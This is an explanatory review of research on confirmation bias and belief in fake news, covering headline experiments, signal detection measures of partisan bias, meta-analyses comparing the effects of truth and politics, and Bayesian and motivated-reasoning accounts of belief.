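# Confirmation bias and fake news: why people believe and share stories that suit them, and what corrections and automated detectors can do

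## What are fake news and confirmation bias, and how are they measured?

Fake news is false or fabricated content in the form of news. It may be a whole invented article on a website that imitates a newspaper, or a made-up headline with a photograph that people share on Facebook. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret, credit and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists had studied this bias for more than half a century before the 2016 American presidential election made fake news a busy research field. If the two are linked, as researchers suspect, a reader should find it easier to believe a false story that suits her politics than one that offends them. This is hard to measure, because a reader who believes false stories that suit her may also more readily believe true ones that do.

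### Fake news and the question of intent

*Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news* (Bryanov and Vziatysheva, 2021), a review of 26 articles, found that researchers most often define fake news as non-factual messages that resemble legitimate news and were created to deceive. In *Belief in False Information* (Walke and Nürnberger, 2026), misinformation misleads unintentionally, disinformation has the function of misleading, and fake news is disinformation presented as journalism. Many psychologists, however, use "misinformation" for any false claim, regardless of intent.

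Intent is hard to use in a definition because readers rarely know the author. It can also change as a story spreads, as when one person invents a story for advertising money and another shares the same text because they believe it. Satire is also hard to classify. A piece from *The Onion* is not meant to deceive, so it is not fake news on the strict definition, but a reader who mistakes it for a report ends up with the same false belief. Walke and Nürnberger avoid the contested terms and write "false information", because those terms already carry assumptions about motive and form.

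The narrow sense is useful for tracing a propaganda campaign or holding its makers responsible, because both require separating lies from reporters' honest mistakes. The wide sense works better for studying readers. In effect, experimenters use it, because they take their false headlines from fact-checking sites, which judge whether a claim is true but seldom why somebody wrote it. Even the wide sense excludes highly partisan reporting that misleads without stating anything quite false.

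### Confirmation bias, from a number game to an umbrella term

The classic experiment on confirmation bias used a number puzzle with no political content. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after every set Wason told them whether it conformed. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

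One first-year student, aged 19, tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four fit the rule, and she announced, wrongly, that the rule was to add two each time. She then tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, which also fit, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. That was wrong too, as were her next two announcements, which reworded much the same idea. She then tried 1, 4, 9 and announced the correct rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order.

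Her tests could not have shown her that "add two" was wrong, because any set that goes up by two also fits the real rule of increasing numbers. She needed to try a set that she expected to fail, such as 2, 4, 7. A yes to that would have ruled out "add two". Only six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average by then, compared with fewer than four for the 22 who first announced a wrong rule.

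Researchers have disputed ever since how much this reveals about human reasoning. The psychologist N. E. Wetherick objected in 1962 that a set of numbers doesn't show why a student chose it. A student may write 3, 5, 7 to support "add two" or to rule out "even numbers". Wason answered with further experiments in which many students still showed no grasp of falsification. Klayman and Ha (1987) raised a deeper objection in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They redescribed the students' habit as a "positive test strategy", which means testing a guess on cases where one expects it to hold. The strategy fails in Wason's game because the students' guesses were narrower than the true rule. If the rule were instead "consecutive even numbers" and the guess were still "add two", the positive test 1, 3, 5 would get a no and refute the guess immediately, while sets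 that break the guess would never expose the error. So the strategy is often sensible, even though it fails in the task Wason built.

By 1998, when Nickerson published the standard review, *Confirmation Bias*, the term covered a whole family of findings. Nickerson writes that it usually means "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence", whereas a barrister builds a one-sided case on purpose. He also separates a motivated form, in which people defend beliefs they wish to keep, from an unmotivated one. Wason's students had no stake in any rule about numbers, but they still looked mostly for confirmation. So a reader may favour stories that suit her without defending a belief she wishes to keep.

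The bias has several parts, and for fake news it pays to keep them separate:

- **Seeking:** choosing sources, stories or tests that are likely to agree with one's view.
- **Interpreting and crediting:** reading the same evidence in one's own favour, or accepting a claim more easily because it fits. Nickerson describes an experiment in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a test. Those who believed that she came from a well-off home placed her above her school grade, and those who believed the opposite placed her below it.
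- **Remembering:** recalling the evidence that fits better than the evidence that does not, or recalling evidence as fitting better than it did.

The classic definitions leave out sharing, which matters a great deal for fake news. A person can share a story without believing it.

Although they share a name, these parts do not always occur together. Vedejová and Čavojová (2021), in *Confirmation bias in information search, interpretation, and memory recall*, tested 199 people on four controversial topics, with tasks for each stage. The bias was clearest in searching. It appeared in interpretation only for the more polarizing topics, and it did not appear in recall, although Nickerson's review includes studies that did find it there. One modest experiment does not settle whether the bias affects memory, but it is a good reason to distrust any claim that "confirmation bias makes people do X"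 if it doesn't specify which part is meant. There is also no well-established test for how much of the bias a given person has. The review in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* found no study with a reliable objective measure.

### The headline experiment

Most of what researchers know about belief in fake news concerns whether people accept a story as true, and it comes from one kind of experiment. Participants judge a series of headlines, some true and some false. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) is a typical example, with 760 American participants.

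Sultan and colleagues began with 225 headlines that an earlier team had collected. The true ones came from mainstream news outlets, and the false ones were stories that fact-checkers such as Snopes had debunked. The earlier team had measured each headline's political lean by asking people to assume it was entirely accurate and rate, on a seven-point scale, whether it would favour Democrats or Republicans. Sultan and colleagues dropped headlines near the middle of that scale, as well as those that nearly everyone had judged correctly or nearly everyone had got wrong. They tested 96 of the rest on 150 new people to check that the lean had not shifted, then dropped headlines that too many people already knew. That left two sets of 32, each with 16 true and 16 false headlines, half of them leaning each way.

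Each participant saw one set of headlines, laid out like Facebook posts with a picture and source, and answered yes or no to "Do you think the above headline is accurate?" Each correct answer earned five pence, which gave participants some reason to answer honestly. At the end, the researchers told everyone which headlines were false. A headline was belief-consistent if its political lean matched the participant's party.

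Researchers who also want to study sharing ask about it separately, because people's answers about accuracy and sharing differ. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, participants rated the accuracy of each of 16 headlines from 1 to 6, then rated on a second scale how likely they would be to share it on social media. Bryanov and Vziatysheva mention a study that used willingness to share to measure belief, and they rightly call this limited, since people share things for many reasons besides thinking them true.

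### Telling partisanship from poor judgement

Suppose a participant believes 40% of the false headlines that suit her side. She might be bad at spotting falsehoods, or she might call nearly every headline true, or only those that flatter her party. Counting her errors on false headlines cannot separate these explanations, but signal detection theory can. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argue for applying it to fake news. The theory comes from research on perception, where it was used to measure how well people pick out a faint signal from noise.

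In a simple model, a reader finds every headline more or less plausible. True headlines seem more plausible than false ones on average, but the plausibilities of the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The reader sets a plausibility threshold and calls any headline above it true. Her answers depend on two separate factors, how far apart the curves are and where she sets the threshold.

Both can be worked out from two proportions. Let *H* be the share of true headlines that she calls true, and *F* the share of false headlines that she calls true. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, larger proportions become positive and smaller ones negative. Then:

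*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The first number, *d′* ("d-prime"), measures discernment, the ability to tell true stories from false ones. Zero means that she does no better than chance. The second, *c*, measures response bias, her general readiness to call stories true or false whatever their accuracy. A negative *c* means a lenient threshold and many "true" answers, and a positive *c* a strict one. (A proportion of exactly 0 or 1 would give an infinite *z*, so researchers nudge it slightly inwards.)

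Now take an invented reader who judges 80 headlines, 20 of each kind.

| Headlines | True ones called true (*H*) | False ones called true (*F*) | *d′* | *c* | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-consistent | 16 of 20 (0.80) | 8 of 20 (0.40) | about 1.10 | about −0.29 | 28 of 40 |
| Belief-inconsistent | 12 of 20 (0.60) | 4 of 20 (0.20) | about 1.10 | about +0.29 | 28 of 40 |

For the belief-consistent headlines, *z*(0.80) is about 0.84 and *z*(0.40) is about −0.25. *d′* is their difference, and *c* is minus half their sum. For the other headlines, the values are 0.25 and −0.84, so *d′* is the same and *c* has the opposite sign.

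She believes twice as many false stories when they suit her, but she also believes more true ones. She tells true stories from false equally well whether or not they suit her. Only her threshold for believing them changes, and it is about 0.59 lower for stories that suit her. A person can therefore be thoroughly partisan without being any worse at telling true from false, which a count of the false stories she believes would not show.

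Real readers show a partisan bias similar to hers. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, used this design with 274 Democrats and Republicans and found an average threshold shift of 0.66, but an average *d′* of only 0.52. The method can also measure bias on topics other than party politics. In *Susceptibility to Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines* (2024), 961 American and British participants showed a strong bias of the same kind on claims about vaccines.

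The shift in *c* does not show what caused it. Batailler and colleagues point out that people would show the same shift if they wanted to protect their political identity, or if they simply treated agreement with what they already know as a sign of truth.

### What the method leaves out

About half the headlines in these experiments are false, but the great majority of news in ordinary life is true, so different mistakes matter there. If the invented reader sees 100 belief-consistent stories, five of them false, then at her usual rates she believes two of the false ones and rejects 19 of the true ones. Her main problem now looks more like undue suspicion than the credulity suggested by the laboratory results.

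The choice of headlines matters at least as much. Sultan and colleagues removed politically neutral stories, and *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* used headlines chosen because Democrats and Republicans had already disagreed about their accuracy. These choices are reasonable for studying partisan bias, but the size of the bias measured this way does not apply directly to an average day's news.

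If a set of headlines is unbalanced, partisan guessing can look like skill at telling true news from false. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* (Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues, 2023) started with 70 true and 70 false headlines. Of these, 39 true ones but only 16 false ones favoured Democrats. A Democrat who knew nothing about the news but called every pro-Democratic headline true and every other one false would have scored a *d′* of about +0.9. A Republican doing the same for the other side would have scored about −0.9. To avoid this problem, Dobbs and colleagues repeated their analyses on 64 headlines, with equal numbers of true and false ones favouring each party.

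Most participants in these studies are American. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 31 headline experiments, all from the United States, where having two main parties makes it easy to label a story as suiting one side or the other. Research elsewhere is growing. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* (Gehle, Schemer and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to claims about Russia's war against Ukraine and found that people in countries with a freer press were better at telling true pro-Russian claims from false ones.

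## How much more do people believe false stories that suit them?

People in headline experiments believe false stories noticeably more when the stories suit their politics. Their belief in true stories that suit them rises by a similar amount, so most of the difference comes from a lower threshold for belief, not from worse detection of false stories. The broadest American evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues, which fitted one signal detection model to 256,337 individual judgments by 11,561 people in 31 experiments. Participants judged about 68% of headlines correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on true headlines as on false ones.

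Political fit, meaning how closely a headline's lean matches the reader's party, shifted response bias by 0.29 in this model (95% interval 0.22 to 0.37). Positive values here mean more "true" answers, the opposite of the sign convention for *c*. Fit changed discernment by 0.10, with an interval that includes zero (−0.01 to 0.20). If there is an effect on discernment, it is probably a small improvement on headlines that fit the reader's politics. If party loyalty blinded people to falsehoods from their own side, discernment would be worse on those headlines.

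Familiarity had a much larger effect. Headlines that participants said they had seen before shifted their answers towards "true" by 1.03, again with no credible change in discernment. The comparison with 0.29 for politics is rough, because only six of the experiments had asked about familiarity and Sultan and colleagues analysed those separately. People probably see more stories that favour their own side, and the model that produced the 0.29 did not account for familiarity. Sultan and colleagues accept that familiarity could explain some or even all of the political effect. The familiarity effect could also be overestimated, because a person who finds a headline believable may be quicker to think she has seen it.

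The meta-analysis also used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. (A farmer had 15 sheep and all but 8 died. How many are left? The tempting answer is 7.) High scorers were much better at telling true headlines from false ones, but political fit also moved their threshold by an extra 0.16. This would be expected if clever people used their reasoning to defend their side. Sultan and colleagues advise caution, because the effect is small and earlier studies with large representative samples had not found it.

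### Truth against political fit

Researchers have judged the size of the political effect by comparing it with the effect of truth, and have reached opposite conclusions. Pennycook and Rand, in *The Psychology of Fake News* (2021), reviewed the experiments done by then and concluded that political fit usually matters much less than truth ("politics does not trump truth"). People typically believe a true story that goes against their politics far more than a false story that suits them. Pennycook and Rand accepted that fit has a clear effect on how much people believe overall, but argued that it doesn't explain why people fail to tell true news from false.

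Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues (2024), in *When politics trumps truth*, found the reverse. They recruited supporters and opponents of Donald Trump in early 2020, explored the data from a first sample of 630, then tested their findings on a second sample of 1,100. Most participants saw eight headlines about Trump, half favourable and half real, mixed with eight on other subjects. The researchers had made up the fake ones. Participants rated how likely the events were to be true, from 1 (not at all likely) to 5 (extremely likely). In the second sample, suiting the participant's side added 1.17 points to a headline's rating, while being true added only 0.51.

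The dispute is about false stories that suit the reader and true stories that don't. The table below gives average ratings for these and the other two combinations, calculated from the published estimates. The second row comes from *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), an experiment with just over 200 participants. It used a longer rating scale than the one in the first row, so the ratings can't be compared between rows, but their order can.

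| Experiment | True, suits the reader | True, does not suit | False, suits the reader | False, does not suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwalbe and colleagues | 3.58 | 2.32 | 2.96 | 1.90 |
| *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* | 5.32 | 3.93 | 3.23 | 2.07 |

In both experiments, readers rated false stories roughly one point higher when the stories suited them. In the first, this put those false stories above true stories that did not suit the reader, but in the second the true stories still rated higher. However, two of the three groups in the 2025 experiment also saw fact-checkers' verdicts, which probably lowered the ratings of false stories and made truth seem to matter more than it otherwise would have.

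A third approach found that people were much more likely to believe true stories than fake ones. In 11 surveys with about 15,000 participants, Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, showed people three true and three false statements about recent national politics. Participants had 60 seconds to pick out the true ones and earned a dollar if they got all three. From the answers, the two economists estimated that 82% of people would pick the true story if shown one typical true story and one typical fake. About 47% would give the true story odds of at least 9 to 1, 3% would be just as confident in the fake, and the remaining half would be unsure.

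In their estimates, a partisan was only about 2 percentage points more likely to pick a true story that reflected well on her party than one that reflected badly on it. Social background mattered far more. An older, richer, college-educated white man was 18 points more likely to pick the true story than a younger, poorer, non-white woman without a college degree.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the headlines used. Schwalbe and colleagues wrote some fairly plausible fake headlines and some outlandish ones, such as a report that Trump had attended a Halloween orgy dressed as the Pope. In their first sample, real headlines got an average rating of 2.95, plausible fakes 2.80 and outlandish fakes 2.11. Real headlines rated 0.14 points higher than plausible fakes and 0.84 points higher than outlandish ones. Political fit added 1.20 points to the ratings of plausible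 fakes and 0.88 to those of outlandish ones. The effect of political fit would therefore have been roughly eight times that of truth with only plausible fakes, and nearly equal to it with only outlandish ones.

Their signal detection results fit this explanation. Discernment (*d′*) was only about 0.34, compared with 1.19 in the experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled. The threshold shift between stories that suited the reader and stories that did not was 0.70, about twice the discernment score. True and false headlines were unusually hard to tell apart in this study, so a headline's truth had little effect on readers' judgments and politics could easily have a larger one.

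That is not a flaw in itself, since people who make up news for a living try to make it plausible. And participants rated even the outlandish fakes that suited them slightly higher than true headlines that did not, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always put truth first.

Most experiments use false stories supplied by fact-checkers, who tend to pick claims that have already spread widely, and nobody knows how typical those stories are. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found three papers that instead used headlines collected from news outlets as they appeared. Participants in those studies were worse than average at telling true headlines from false ones, and they leaned towards belief, whereas participants in the full set leaned slightly towards doubt. All three papers were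 American, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that most experiments overstate how well people judge fresh news.

The political content of the headlines matters as much as their plausibility. Every political headline in the experiment by Schwalbe and colleagues was about Trump, an unusually divisive subject among Americans. To avoid hand-picking items, Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, randomly drew 40 suitable political items from 775,282 on Google News and another 40 from 710 on three fact-checking sites, all from the nine months to May 2020. Of these 80 items, 49 were true and 31 were false. Then 1,393 Americans each rated the accuracy of eight items on a scale from 0 to 6.

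For a reader in the middle of the political scale, being true added 0.86 points to an item's rating, and suiting the reader's politics added 0.14. Political fit had a larger effect among readers who called themselves extremely liberal. In the same models, it added about 0.56 points for them, half as much as the 1.13 points added by truth. For extremely conservative readers, truth added about 0.6 points and political fit had no detectable effect.

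Politics probably has a small effect here because most news is only mildly partisan. Clemm von Hohenberg counted an item as suiting the reader if it leaned toward the reader's side at all, and a random sample includes many items that barely lean. The stories in Angelucci and Prat's quizzes were also mild. On a scale from 1 (very unfavourable to Republicans) to 5 (very favourable), the true ones averaged 2.91, with a standard deviation of 0.43. A random sample is the better guide to everyday news, but Clemm von Hohenberg's does not fully match it, because nearly 40% of its items were false.

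Angelucci and Prat also gave their participants an easier task. A panel of journalists had chosen the three most important stories of the month, so many people would already have heard of them. Participants knew that exactly three statements were true, and they had money at stake. Two teams of researchers found in 2015, as Angelucci and Prat note, that paying people for correct answers makes them less inclined to give answers that favor their party. The quiz is a good measure of whether Americans know the main political news, but it is less informative about how they judge an obscure claim they see on Facebook with nothing to compare it to.

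In Stanford's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth*, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gives the team's explanation for finding more partisanship than others did. The team made up its fake headlines, left out the names of the sources, and told participants that the study was about memory and communication. People who know that a researcher is testing them on fake news may well try harder to be accurate. The evidence on naming sources is mixed. Sultan and colleagues found better discernment in experiments that named the source, but Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference in their larger collection of experiments.

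People's bias towards stories that suit their party can grow just before an election. A separate paper, *Beliefs About Political News in the Run-up to an Election* (Angelucci, Gutmann and Prat, 2024), compared a quiz from the last days before the 2020 presidential election with quizzes at other times. Outside the election period, people were 4% more likely to pick out the true story if it favoured their party, compared with 11% just before the election. Nieman Lab's *Are people more likely to accurately evaluate misinformation when the political stakes are high?* (2024) has a simpler version of the result. People were normally 7 percentage points more likely to call a story true if it was very favourable to their party than if it was very unfavourable, and this gap grew to 17 points just before the vote.

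This evidence comes from a single election, and it does not easily explain the Stanford result. The Stanford team collected its data between 31 January and 17 February 2020, almost nine months before the election (Dolan, 2024, *Troubling study shows "politics can trump truth" to a surprising degree*). But the Senate acquitted Trump in his first impeachment trial during those weeks, so partisan feeling may have been high anyway.

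A single ratio between the effects of truth and politics on belief means little, because a researcher can raise or lower it by choosing more plausible fakes or more partisan subjects. It is more useful to ask whether people who fall for false claims do so because they are poor at telling true from false or because they are partisan. Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation*, measured the two separately in four experiments with 2,423 participants. According to PsyPost's *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility, study suggests*, poor discernment played a minor part. The researchers linked the partisan difference to overconfidence, one of several competing explanations of the bias.

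### Disbelieving true news

Schwalbe and colleagues concluded that people's resistance to unwelcome true news was a bigger problem than their acceptance of welcome false news. The ratings in the table fit this conclusion, since true stories that did not suit the reader averaged 2.68 points below the top of the scale, while false stories that did averaged 1.96 points above the bottom. Political fit also made more difference to ratings of true headlines (1.27 points) than of false ones (1.07), and the 2025 experiment found a similar gap.

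The scale weakens the first comparison because only one answer amounted to a flat no. A rating of 2 meant "slightly likely" and 3 meant "reasonably likely", so false stories that suited the reader, at 2.96, were rated almost exactly "reasonably likely". Lopsided scales like this can make people look sceptical. Pfänder and Altay excluded one paper from their meta-analysis for using a similar scale, after noticing that its results strongly favoured their own hypothesis about scepticism. In the second comparison, the larger gap on true headlines could mean that people rejected unwelcome truths or that they embraced welcome ones, and ratings of fakes have less room to fall.

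Pfänder and Altay provide stronger evidence because they cover many scales and subjects. They measured scepticism by comparing how far people rated true news below the top of the scale with how far they rated false news above the bottom. A positive score means that people erred more by doubting true news than by believing false news. In the 31 samples where researchers had varied political fit, the score was 0.58 for headlines that went against the reader's politics and −0.20 for headlines that matched them. Political fit had no significant effect on discernment, which agrees with the American meta-analysis.

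Pfänder and Altay take this to mean that people are too sceptical of the other side's news but not gullible about their own. The excess scepticism is well supported, but the claim about gullibility depends on treating −0.20 as zero, and its interval (−0.42 to 0.01) only just includes zero. These numbers are compatible with some gullibility about one's own side's news, though it would be smaller than the scepticism about the other side's.

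Pfänder and Altay's results also bear on the dispute over whether truth or politics matters more. The 0.78 difference between the two scepticism scores is the sum of the shifts for true and false headlines, so political fit moved the average headline's rating by about half that, or 0.39. Truth moved ratings by 1.12 across the whole collection. The two figures come from different sets of studies, but they suggest that truth matters roughly three times as much as politics for real headlines, most of them fact-checked. That is closer to Pennycook and Rand's position than to the Stanford team's. However, Pfänder and Altay excluded experiments with headlines made up by researchers, the kind of study in which politics mattered most.

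### Differences between the parties

Partisan bias seems to be about equal on the left and the right. Sultan and colleagues found no credible difference between Democrats and Republicans in the effect of political fit. An earlier meta-analysis, *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* by Ditto and colleagues (2018), covered research on political information in general and found almost identical correlations for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

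Individual studies differ on which political side is more biased. Clemm von Hohenberg found more bias among liberals. Schwalbe and colleagues found some evidence of more bias among Trump's supporters, but the evidence is weak for belief. His supporters and opponents put politics ahead of truth to the same degree in their larger sample, and opponents did so somewhat more in the smaller one. Supporters appeared more biased overall only when the researchers compared people with equally firm views and included other measures, such as one-sided media habits.

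Republicans in the American meta-analysis were clearly worse than Democrats at discernment, which means telling true headlines from false ones. The gap was 0.42 on a scale where the average was 1.19, which is sizeable, and it appears in enough studies that chance is not a good explanation. Republicans were also slightly more likely to call any headline true.

The choice of headlines might explain why some studies find one political side better at telling true news from false. In an experiment by Pennycook and Rand, Clinton voters were better at this than Trump voters across 24 headlines. Clemm von Hohenberg reran the comparison 500 times, each time with a random 16 of the 24 and the same balance of true and false, left and right. Democrats did significantly better in only 49.2% of these runs. In a random sample of 80 items, liberals were again more discerning, but the false items leaned more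 conservative than the true ones. When Clemm von Hohenberg used politically balanced subsets, the gap in discernment between liberals and conservatives tended to disappear, and so did the difference in bias.

Balancing the headlines does not always remove the gap between the two sides' voters. Faragó, Krekó and Orosz (2023), in *Hungarian, lazy, and biased*, tested 991 Hungarians with equal numbers of true and false headlines for and against Viktor Orbán's government, plus some neutral ones. Opposition voters were better than government voters at telling true from false, whichever way the headlines leaned. As in the American data, people were slightly more discerning about news that suited them.

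The governing party in Hungary was conservative, so this result could mean that conservatives are less discerning by temperament, or it could reflect the news they follow. Faragó and colleagues describe pro-government outlets there as regularly broadcasting disinformation, and people who live with such media might do badly on these tests whatever their temperament. Sultan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the American gap, since misinformation in the United States has tended to favour Republican positions. None of these experiments can separate the effect of a reader's temperament from the effect of the news she is used to. The American meta-analysis also excluded independents, so its results leave out part of the public.

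We can't work out how many false stories each side believes from a gap in discernment alone, because the number also depends on how many each side sees. Clemm von Hohenberg simulated readers who mostly see news from their own side. Liberals in the simulation saw about 14 false items on average and conservatives 25, so conservatives would have formed more false beliefs even if they had judged each item as well as liberals did.

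## Is this motivated reasoning or a reasonable use of prior beliefs?

People apply a lower threshold to stories that suit their side. This could be motivated reasoning, which means they believe the stories partly because they want them to be true. It could also be an ordinary use of prior beliefs, since anyone judging a new claim has to start from what they already believe. For a long time, many psychologists thought a 1979 experiment on the death penalty had shown that people are irrational in judging claims this way.

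### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. Students first read a card with one study's result and reported how far it had changed their minds, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's methods and criticisms of it, rated how well it was done and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in a short essay, and again reported any change of mind. They repeated these steps with the other study.

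Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that favoured it 3.1 points higher for quality than the study against it, while opponents rated the favourable study 1.8 points lower. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

The experiment replicates well, but it does not show that people polarize, because it relies on their own estimates of how much their views have changed. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, gave the same materials to 118 Americans online and got the same pattern, with larger reported changes. Guess and Coppock also report that no replication comparing people's views before and after they saw the evidence has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, called genuine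 polarization "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

The original experiment also had no control group, because every student read both studies. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for and against the death penalty, and found that supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. In 1979, too, the two groups moved the same way when students had read only a card stating a study's result, and they moved apart only after reading the details and criticisms. Polarization may still occur in harsher conditions. In *Confronting core issues*, the language model GPT-3 wrote arguments against each participant's most deeply held views, and polarization appeared only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

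The finding that people rate the two studies unevenly is much better supported. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, look harder for ways to refute them and judge them weaker. Partisans treat headlines in a similar way, and this uneven scrutiny is what needs explaining.

### What a perfectly rational reader would do

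Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a reader gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose two readers see the same news report of a political scandal. Beforehand, one put the probability that the scandal was real at 0.70, and the other put it at 0.20. Both accept that the report is three times as likely to appear if the scandal is real, so both multiply their odds by three. The believer's odds rise from 2.33 (0.70/0.30) to 7, a probability of about 0.88. The doubter's odds rise from 0.25 (0.20/0.80) to 0.75, a probability of about 0.43. If a researcher then asks whether the report is true, the believer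 will answer yes and the doubter will answer no. In a headline experiment, this would count as partisan bias, even if neither reader cared who was involved.

A surprising report is also evidence about whoever published it. Suppose neither reader knows the outlet, and each thinks it equally likely to be sound, meaning it always gets such stories right, or worthless, meaning it decides what to publish by tossing a coin. These assumptions produce the ratio of three, because the outlet has a 75% chance of publishing the report if the scandal is real and a 25% chance if it is not. The doubter expects a sound outlet to publish this report only 20% of the time, compared with 50% for a worthless one, so seeing it makes her trust the outlet less. The believer expects a sound outlet to publish it 70% of the time, so seeing it makes her trust the outlet more.

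| | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the scandal is real, before the report | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Probability that the scandal is real, after the report | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Probability that the outlet is sound, before the report | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability that the outlet is sound, after the report | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Likelihood ratio of the outlet's next report, on an unrelated subject | 3.8 | 1.8 |

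After one story, the outlet's next report should shift the believer's odds about twice as much as the doubter's. A reader who distrusts an outlet because it keeps printing things she finds implausible may therefore be reasoning correctly, but if her initial beliefs were badly wrong, her view of the outlet will be too.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that the same evidence can even move rational people's beliefs about the claim itself in opposite directions. Two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. If one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, they will draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

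Jern and colleagues use a similar idea to explain the death-penalty result. They imagine a participant, Alice, who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. She assumes that studies usually reach the right answer when the experts are right, but that when the experts are wrong, their bias makes the results no better than a coin toss. Two conflicting studies are therefore much more likely if the experts are wrong. Since Alice thinks the experts probably disagree with her, conflicting studies are what she would expect if she were right, and her confidence rises from 80% to about 88%. Bob's assumptions are the mirror image of hers, and his confidence that the death penalty deters murder falls from 20% to about 12%.

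Nobody knows whether the Stanford students thought anything like this. Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 experiment can't rule it out, so the experiment doesn't prove that the students were irrational.

The Bayesian defence doesn't cover predictable changes in belief, however. A Bayesian who expects to become more confident in a claim should already be more confident in it now. Yet people can often predict which way their opinions will drift, for example when they move somewhere with a strong political lean. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian models cannot make such predictable polarization rational, whatever background beliefs people hold. He thinks it can still be rational, but only if we drop some of the standard assumptions.

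### Why most experiments cannot separate wishes from beliefs

In most experiments, a partisan who wants a story to be true and one who finds it plausible would give the same answers. Researchers can't randomly assign people a party, so they vary the headline. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, point out that this changes other things along with political motivation. A headline about a corrupt Republican is more welcome to a Democrat than one about a corrupt Democrat, but it also fits better with what she has read about Republicans. If she is more likely to believe it, either could be the reason.

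One response is to measure wishes and beliefs separately. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes an experiment in which Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy, some without knowing its result. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to bias in these judgments. But as Hutmacher and colleagues note, a person may believe a policy works because she wants it to, or support it because she believes it works, so measuring the two does not fully separate them.

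### Messages with nothing to learn from

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, took prior beliefs out of the comparison. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions. In one, they were told that the murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008 and had to guess the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each participant gave the number she thought equally likely to be too high or too low. She then read a message that the true answer was higher or lower than her guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and she estimated the chance that it came from True News. Accurate guesses and estimates improved her chance of a $10 bonus.

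Suppose she guesses 50 and then reads that the answer is greater than 50. True News would send this message if the answer is above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer is below. By guessing 50, she has said that these are equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should learn nothing about the source. This holds whatever her politics, because the message compares the answer with her own guess. In Thaler's model, a motivated reasoner multiplies the odds by one more factor, which is larger for messages she would like to be true. With the likelihood ratio fixed at 1, any consistent difference in how she judges welcome and unwelcome messages should come from that factor.

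Participants rated messages favouring their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages against it, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. People trusted favourable messages about 4 points more, and unfavourable ones about 5 points less, than messages on neutral questions such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. They also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on the political topics. Their first guesses tended to be wrong in the direction that suited them, and a false message always pushed them further from the truth. The main results held up in a replication a year later.

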